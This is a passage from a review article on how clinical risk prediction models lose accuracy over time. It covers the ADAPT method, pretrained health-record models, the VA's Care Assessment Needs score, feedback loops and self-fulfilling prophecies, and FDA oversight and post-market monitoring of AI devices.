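2. Average the weights of all these models in many different proportions, and measure each mixture's prediction error on the second half. Keep the mixtures whose error is below a limit. These stand for plausible future relationships between predictors and outcome.
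3. Look for the model that would perform best if the least favourable of those futures came true. An approximation reduces this search to choosing the retained mixture closest to the current model.

A mixture has the form

β_mix = γ0 × β_current + γ1 × β_1 + γ2 × β_2 + …

where each β is a set of weights and the proportions γ are zero or more and add up to 1. The limit on the error is

limit = ½ × (error of the current model + error of the best mixture of past models)

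In a hypothetical model with one weight, the current year's data give a value of 0.2, and the best mixture of past models gives 0.7. On the second half of the current patients, the errors are 0.120 and 0.100, so the limit is halfway between them, at 0.110. If the error follows a simple curve with its lowest point at 0.7, every weight from about 0.35 to 0.7 is within the limit. ADAPT uses 0.35, the closest of these to 0.2, which removes half of the extra error.

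Under the published formulas, ADAPT uses past models only when they predict current patients better than the current model does. Otherwise, the current model is already within the limit, and ADAPT returns it unchanged. This agrees with the team's simulations, in which ADAPT moved closer to the current-year model as it was given more current data. The method seems to protect a hospital mainly against imprecise weights from a small recent sample, and less against future changes.

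ADAPT needs only the weights of past models, so a hospital can use it without keeping or sharing old patient records. In their mathematics, Xiong and colleagues assume that case mix stays the same and only the effects of predictors change. They acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

### What ADAPT gained and what it gave up

The team tested ADAPT on suicide risk in 412,943 patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area. The records run from 2005 to 2022, although the article's abstract gives 2021 as the final year. For each patient, the team picked one visit at random and predicted whether the patient would attempt suicide within a year. The predictors were age, gender, race and counts of 103 diagnoses, medicines, procedures and laboratory tests from the previous year.

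They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and applied them to later years. To measure ageing, they compared an old model with one newly trained by the same method, both tested on the same year:

loss = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

Losses are given as a share of the new model's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.50, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.77 is a loss of 10%. The table also includes TransGLM, an existing method that pulls the current model towards similar past ones.

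| Training method | Average AUROC, same year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.57% | 7.65% |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.46% | 18.0% |
| Most recent year only | 0.763 | – | Over 17% |
| Worst case (maximin) | 0.730 | 3.47% | 5.16% |

Maximin's AUROC fell the least over eight years, but it started lower. Applying the losses to the same-year averages gives an AUROC of about 0.79 for an eight-year-old ADAPT model, compared with 0.73 for a new maximin model. A hospital that chose maximin for its smaller loss would have had worse predictions throughout than one that chose ADAPT.

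In this test, ADAPT was more accurate than the most-recent-year model even on patients from that year, because one year had too few suicide attempts to estimate more than 100 weights well. Pooling the data from all the years achieved about 70% of that improvement. With many more current patients, moving towards older models would be more likely to reduce present accuracy, but ADAPT is designed to stop doing so in that case.

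The team also applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. On Duke's 2020 patients, models trained for earlier years had an average AUROC of 0.800 with ADAPT, 0.771 with pooling, 0.758 with the most recent year only and 0.730 with maximin. The four methods ranked in the same order as in Boston.

The eight-year losses are less certain than the two-year ones. The models were trained for 2010 to 2020, so only three comparisons are eight years apart, and all three span the switch to ICD-10. The team identified suicide attempts using both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, so the switch may have changed both the predictors and which attempts were counted. All the methods used predictors that grouped related codes, much as Nestor and colleagues recommend, and the losses might have been larger without this grouping.

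A more serious gap is that Xiong and colleagues report only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration. In the veterans' hospitals and in most of the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, calibration failed while discrimination remained stable. Xiong's team trained on every patient who attempted suicide, plus 20 who did not for each one who did, so about 4.8% of the training patients had the outcome, regardless of the true rate. Unless developers correct for this, the model's probabilities don't estimate a patient's actual risk. ADAPT's rankings may stay accurate for longer, but a hospital would still need to check and recalibrate the probabilities.

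### Models pretrained on millions of records

Another way to use more data is to train a general model on many patients before fitting it to a particular outcome. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues did this with records from Stanford's hospitals. They arranged each patient's diagnoses, tests, procedures and medicines by day and trained a neural network to predict the next day's codes. The network converted each patient's history into 800 numbers, which they used as predictors in a logistic regression. A comparison model used counts of recorded codes instead.

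Both models trained on admissions from 2009 to 2012 and made predictions for patients up to 2021. For outcomes where discrimination declined noticeably, the pretrained model lost an average of 3% of its AUROC after five to nine years, compared with 7% for the count-based model. For transfer to intensive care, the pretrained model lost 3.3% in 2017–2021 and the count-based model lost 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, however, the pretrained model lost more, 7.3% compared with 4.4%. Calibration results were mixed.

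Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining captures relationships between codes, which change less than the link between any one code and an outcome. Giving the network each diagnosis's broader categories as well as its specific code may also have helped, because part of the input would stay the same if staff began using a different specific code. Pretraining on more patients improved discrimination further, but the larger datasets also included more recent years, so the improvement could have come from size, recency or both.

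Hospitals still need to adapt pretrained models to their own data. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) reports that outcome models built on pretrained networks can perform much worse on a new dataset, and that further training on the new data helps. In *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025), more than 20% of medical codes did not match between health systems until the developers aligned them. Both studies concern differences between places, but a hospital that replaces its record system faces much the same problem.

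### Two German hospitals where discrimination held

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, ordinary training seemed to be enough to keep the models useful. The study covered about 370,000 hospital stays at a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre in Germany, and tested models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury on patients from 2018 or 2019 to 2021. No model's AUROC differed significantly between years, even during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but net benefit (the balance of correct and false alerts) did not change significantly at the thresholds the researchers considered relevant.

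The share of patients with a sepsis alert at the community hospital nevertheless rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. For each patient with sepsis, about seven patients had an alert in 2018 and about ten in 2021. The study links the rise in alerts to the growing number of observations in patients' records, so changes in record-keeping may have affected these models too.

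Net benefit was not sensitive to this change because the alert threshold was low, at a predicted risk of 2.67%. At that threshold, a false alarm lowers net benefit by 0.027 (0.0267 / 0.9733) times the amount that a correctly flagged patient raises it. If all the extra alerts were false, they would reduce net benefit by as much as missing about one sepsis case in eleven. A statistical test could easily fail to detect a loss of that size, even though staff would have 45% more alerts to deal with.

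The German models were also tested under easier conditions than those in Boston. Their test patients came at most four years after the training data, whereas the Boston studies spanned a period when the record codes were completely replaced. The researchers also discarded the heart centre's records from before 2017 because staff had recorded too few cases of delirium. This removed one known change before training. Kidney injury had the steadiest calibration in Germany but the large fall in AUROC in Boston, so the condition itself can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that their kidney injury model stayed calibrated because laboratory values defined the outcome, while sepsis and delirium depended on diagnosis codes assigned at discharge.

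The choice of predictors may also have helped. Clinicians working with the developers removed predictors that typically appear only after staff suspect the condition, along with certain tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. These are the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues describe, and a model without them should be less vulnerable to changes in testing habits. However, the study did not compare models with and without these predictors, and several of its authors work for Dedalus HealthCare, which developed the models.

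The researchers measured the models' performance at the end of each stay, when the record was nearly complete. Diagnosis codes don't record when sepsis or delirium began, so the researchers could not tell whether an alert came before or after onset. The high AUROCs, from 0.90 to 0.98, don't measure how well the models would warn doctors early in a stay, or whether that ability would last.

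## The veterans' Care Assessment Needs score: drift in a model in daily use

The researchers in Boston, Stanford and Germany tested their models on stored records, so the test predictions could not affect anyone's care. By contrast, staff at the US veterans' health system (the VA) use the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score every day. This model ranks more than 5 million veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. When staff act on the score, they can change the outcomes later used to judge its accuracy.

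### What the score does

Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied version 2.5 of the score, a logistic regression that the VA trained on records from 2016 and put into use in January 2019. Its predictors include age, diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results, vital signs and recent use of health care. Every week the VA calculates a probability for each veteran in primary care who is not in hospital, then converts the probabilities into percentile ranks from 0 to 99. A score of 90 or more puts a veteran in the top tenth, whatever the actual risk in that tenth.

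Ravi Parikh, the study's last author, says in HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI* that thousands of VA clinicians and managers use the score. It helps them make decisions about individual veterans and choose where to put services such as care programmes for high-risk patients.

Kolla and colleagues analyzed 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans, taking one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020 and checking outcomes the following March. They applied the original weights in every year, even before version 2.5 was in use. In the table, veterans with scores in the top tenth count as flagged. Sensitivity is the share of veterans with an event (a hospital stay or death) who were flagged. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged veterans who had an event.

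| Scored in December | Veterans with an event | Average predicted risk | O:E | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 1.02 | 48.4% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 1.02 | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 1.00 | 47.3% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 0.80 | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 0.80 | 48.0% | 14.3% |

No measure changed significantly between 2016 and 2018. By 2020 the PPV had fallen by four percentage points, and the false positive rate, the share of veterans without an event whom the score flagged, had risen from 8.5% to 8.8%. Kolla and colleagues calculate that this rise amounts to 18,288 additional false positives. In the last year studied, the score flagged about 470,000 veterans who had no event, so the increase was about 4%. The AUROC stayed stable, but predicted and observed risks no longer agreed among the veterans at highest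 risk.

### Fewer events and a fixed top tenth

When a model always flags the same share of patients, its PPV follows from three numbers:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / share flagged

Prevalence here is the share of all veterans who had an event. In 2016 the formula gives 48.4% × 3.76% / 9.99%, or 18.2%. The flagged share is 9.99% rather than 10% because of ties in the ranking. If prevalence falls to 2.97% and sensitivity stays the same, the PPV drops to 14.4%. The actual figure was 14.3%, so almost all of the decline came from the lower prevalence. The false positive rate also had to rise, because the score still flagged a tenth of veterans while fewer veterans had an event.

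The score separated high-risk from low-risk veterans about as well in 2020 as in 2016. Flagged veterans were 8.3 times as likely to have an event as unflagged veterans in 2020, compared with 8.4 times in 2016. Even a perfect ranking would have had a lower PPV in 2020. The score flagged 10% of veterans and only 2.97% had an event, so at most 29.7% of those flagged could have had one, compared with 37.6% in 2016.

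Recalibration would correct the probabilities, which were about a quarter too high on average in the last two years. It would not change which veterans are flagged by percentile, a point Kolla and colleagues make about percentile scores in general. If the threshold had been a probability, recalibration would have raised the PPV by flagging fewer veterans, but the score would have missed more of those who had an event, as with the surgical readmission model.

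The better kind of threshold depends on what the flag is for. If a clinic has staff to telephone a tenth of its patients, the tenth at highest risk is still the right group to call when hospital stays become rarer. But if a treatment is worthwhile only above a certain risk, flagging a fixed share of patients will gradually include people who should not have it.

### Removing predictors and retraining

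Nineteen of the score's inputs had shifted markedly by 2020. Most were laboratory results, vital signs or measures of health care use, such as office visits, telephone consultations and hospital admissions. Kolla and colleagues retrained the model on the 2016 data, first leaving out all nineteen inputs and then leaving out one type at a time. Neither change reduced the drift on any measure.

Leaving out a predictor does not change how many events happen, so with fewer events the PPV could recover only if the new model found a larger share of them. To return the PPV to its 2016 level, the model's sensitivity would have had to rise from 48% to about 61%. The team also planned to compare these models with one retrained on 2018 and 2019 data using all the predictors, but the article's main text does not report the result. Retraining on newer data would also have to raise sensitivity to restore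 the PPV, because it cannot change the number of events either.

### Was the pandemic the cause?

Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept people away from hospitals. Their yearly figures only partly fit this explanation. The PPV fell most between 2018 and 2019, from 18.4% to 15.7%, but they compared only 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, which leaves out that change.

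The 90-day outcome period for December 2019 ran until March 2020. The pandemic disrupted American hospitals from about the middle of that month, so it overlapped with roughly the last fifth of the period. Hospital stays and deaths fell by a fifth compared with the year before. The pandemic alone could explain this only if they had stopped almost completely in those last weeks.

Something besides the pandemic probably contributed to the fall in events. The article lists better data and new diagnostic criteria among the general reasons why the frequency of an outcome can change, and the records may also have missed some stays outside VA hospitals. The pandemic better explains the shift in inputs, most of which occurred between 2019 and 2020. The study ends in 2020, so it can't show whether events became more common again. The VA has since introduced version 3.0 of the score.

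### A quality measure that depends on the score

Several VA offices track the share of veterans with high-risk CAN scores who receive palliative care. Under the version of this measure that Kolla and colleagues used, the share was 2.89% in 2018, 2.61% in 2019 and 2.76% in 2020. Meanwhile, among the high-risk veterans who received palliative care, the proportion who had no event rose from 61% to 69%.

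These figures make it possible to work out whether palliative care itself changed. For every 10,000 flagged veterans:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an event | 1,845 | 1,428 |
| Of these, received palliative care | 112 (6.1%) | 85 (6.0%) |
| Had no event | 8,155 | 8,572 |
| Of these, received palliative care | 177 (2.2%) | 191 (2.2%) |
| All who received palliative care | 289 | 276 |

Almost exactly the same share of each group received palliative care in both years. The measure fell because fewer people in the flagged group went on to have an event, and those people were the most likely to receive this care. A manager comparing the two years would have seen a small decline in palliative care caused by a change in who counted as high-risk.

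Parikh worries that a nearly steady measure can hide such a change and that officials may then use the measure to allocate money. He suggests pausing such measures during a disruption. But "false positive" is a harsh label here because, as he says, palliative care can help people who are not about to die. A veteran with advanced cancer who stays out of hospital for 90 days was not necessarily referred by mistake.

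### How a model in use changes its own data

Fewer events among flagged patients can also mean that the model is working. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure never falls, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. A more effective response makes the model look worse, so staff may stop using it.

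Retraining on those outcomes can do more harm than ignoring them. Suppose a care programme has room for 1,000 patients and lowers their risk of a hospital stay by 30%. Without the programme, the 1,000 patients in group A each have a 20% risk, and the 1,000 patients in group B each have a 16% risk. Each year the hospital retrains its model on the previous year's outcomes and enrols the group with the higher predicted risk.

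| Model | Predicted risk, A | Predicted risk, B | Group enrolled | Hospital stays, A | Hospital stays, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before the programme | 20% | 16% | A | 140 | 160 | 300 |
| Retrained after year 1 | 14% | 16% | B | 200 | 112 | 312 |
| Retrained after year 2 | 20% | 11.2% | A | 140 | 160 | 300 |

After the first retraining, the people who need the programme most lose their places, because its benefit makes them look healthy in the training data. Each retrained model correctly describes the previous year, when a different group was in the programme. Training on several years at once would make the swings smaller, but the model would still estimate risk under a mixture of past care instead of risk without the programme.

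The published rates suggest that care prompted by the CAN score was not the main cause of the decline. If that care had prevented the missing events, event rates should have fallen most among flagged veterans. In the first year of use, they fell by 15% among flagged veterans and by 24% among everyone else. By 2020, they had fallen by 23% and 25% respectively since 2018. This evidence is indirect, because staff can also act on scores below 90, and older versions of the score may already have influenced care in the years used for comparison. Also, some of the care, such as palliative care, is not mainly intended to prevent deaths.

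### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In the sepsis example, doctors give more treatment to patients with a poor outlook. When treatment is scarce or burdensome, they may instead reserve it for patients who are likely to do well. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) examine this second case in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

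For example, suppose a hospital wants to spare some patients near the end of life the side effects of radiotherapy, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helped most.

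Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 patients have slow tumours and 500 have fast ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast tumours survive for six months. Without it, six-month survival stays at 60% for slow tumours but drops to 25% for fast ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 300 | 300 |
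| Survivors, fast tumours | 200 | 125 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Seventy-five more patients die under the policy, but the model's discrimination improves because the policy widens the difference between the two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many such situations and found that harmful policies could improve the model's AUROC even when the treatment effect was of ordinary size. In some simulations, the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

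Calibration would reveal a problem in this example, because the model predicted 500 deaths and 575 patients died. But if the hospital recalibrated the model, it would predict 25% survival for fast tumours, and the decision not to treat them would seem even more justified. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same feedback loop for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. In their hypothetical case, a model gives patients with lung failure after a stem cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or more, so these patients go without it and die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would never find out that it could now save some of these patients.

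Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after it is put into use only if, for every kind of patient, the treatment did not change or had no effect. This is because its predictions would have to match the true risk under both the old treatment policy and the new one. A model that succeeds in improving treatment decisions therefore shouldn't stay perfectly calibrated.

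The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and nothing else changes. In a real hospital, a rise in baseline risk could cancel out the benefit of better treatment and leave calibration intact. So whether accuracy falls or stays steady doesn't by itself show whether patients are better off.

### Finding out whether a model helps

The most reliable test is a cluster-randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign wards, clinics or doctors to have access to the model or not. They then compare patient outcomes in the two groups. Changes such as a pandemic affect both groups, so they don't distort the comparison.

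Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take years, during which the model may go out of date. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that American regulators had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions.

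Without a trial, a hospital can compare treatments and outcomes in important groups of patients before and after it introduces a model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other changes over the same period can distort such a comparison. For example, events among the VA's flagged veterans fell 15% from 2018 to 2019. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed that fall to the CAN score, although events fell more among veterans who were not flagged.

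Developers can also change the model to predict a patient's risk without the care programme, using the causal methods proposed for statins. Such a model could keep ranking group A above group B after the programme started, but it would need records of who received the programme and why. Many hospitals could start with a simpler step, recording how often staff follow a model's recommendations. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest this because a drop in accuracy means something different when staff usually act on the warnings than when they ignore them.

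Van Geloven and colleagues mention the more cautious option of restricting ordinary prediction models to purposes other than treatment decisions, such as planning care. That would be hard to enforce for a score like CAN, which is used for both care planning and treatment decisions.

### Who has to monitor deployed models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most reached the market because the FDA judged them "substantially equivalent" to an existing device. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025) explain in *FDA Oversight* that the agency's rules were designed for devices that do not change.

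A manufacturer that wants to update its model can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the intended updates and the monitoring. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer does not need new approval for each of those updates. This removes an obstacle to regular recalibration, which kept the VA's surgical models accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the monitoring described in the FDA's published principles and recommended by the European Medicines Agency mostly concerns predictive performance. A manufacturer could follow its plan exactly, retrain the model when accuracy fell, and still repeat the mistake with groups A and B. To prevent this, the plan would also have to cover changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

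Many prediction models are outside these rules. American law exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, provided clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, has told Congress that recent FDA guidance clarifies which tools are exempt but does not require their makers to disclose how the tools work. ECRI also opposes proposals to extend the exemption to more tools that give a single recommendation. A separate federal proposal, HTI-5, would have removed more than half the criteria for certifying health record software, including some on decision support, according to ECRI's *AI Resources*.

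Models that hospitals build themselves are another difficult case. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that they are neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Kolla and colleagues go further and call for regular audits and recertification of clinical risk models in general, with official limits on acceptable drift.

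### Monitoring in practice

The FDA has been preparing to follow devices more closely after they reach hospitals. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes research on detecting changes in a device's inputs, monitoring its outputs and finding why its performance changes. The agency has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. In October 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's priorities for new guidance.

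On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced a contract from the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said that it was looking for hospitals to help design the monitoring system. He gave no timetable and named no hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

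Yesil (2026) adds in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the project will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If data collection starts only after recruitment ends, the first full results cannot appear before spring 2028. The project covers devices, so it may not include exempt software or models that hospitals build for their own use.

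ECRI also runs a reporting network, which it has extended to errors and near misses involving AI. Such reports are useful when somebody notices a device malfunction, but they are unlikely to reveal gradual drift. A doctor who saw ten flagged veterans could expect about two to have an event in 2018 and between one and two in 2020. Detecting that difference requires counting outcomes across many patients.

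Such counting can take years, even in a health system with excellent data. The CAN score's PPV had dropped by March 2020, and Kolla and colleagues published their findings in August 2025. The VA may have noticed the drop earlier through its own checks, which the article doesn't describe. Parikh says that corrections too often come only after a retrospective study has found a problem. Jenkins and colleagues list practical reasons why continual updating is rare, including a lack of funding, software and expertise.

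Hospitals also need to decide in advance how to respond to a warning. Parikh recommends a committee to review each model's performance and effects on patients, and a written plan for when to recalibrate or suspend the model. Schabacker asks who has the authority to override a device, take it out of use and decide that it is safe to bring back.
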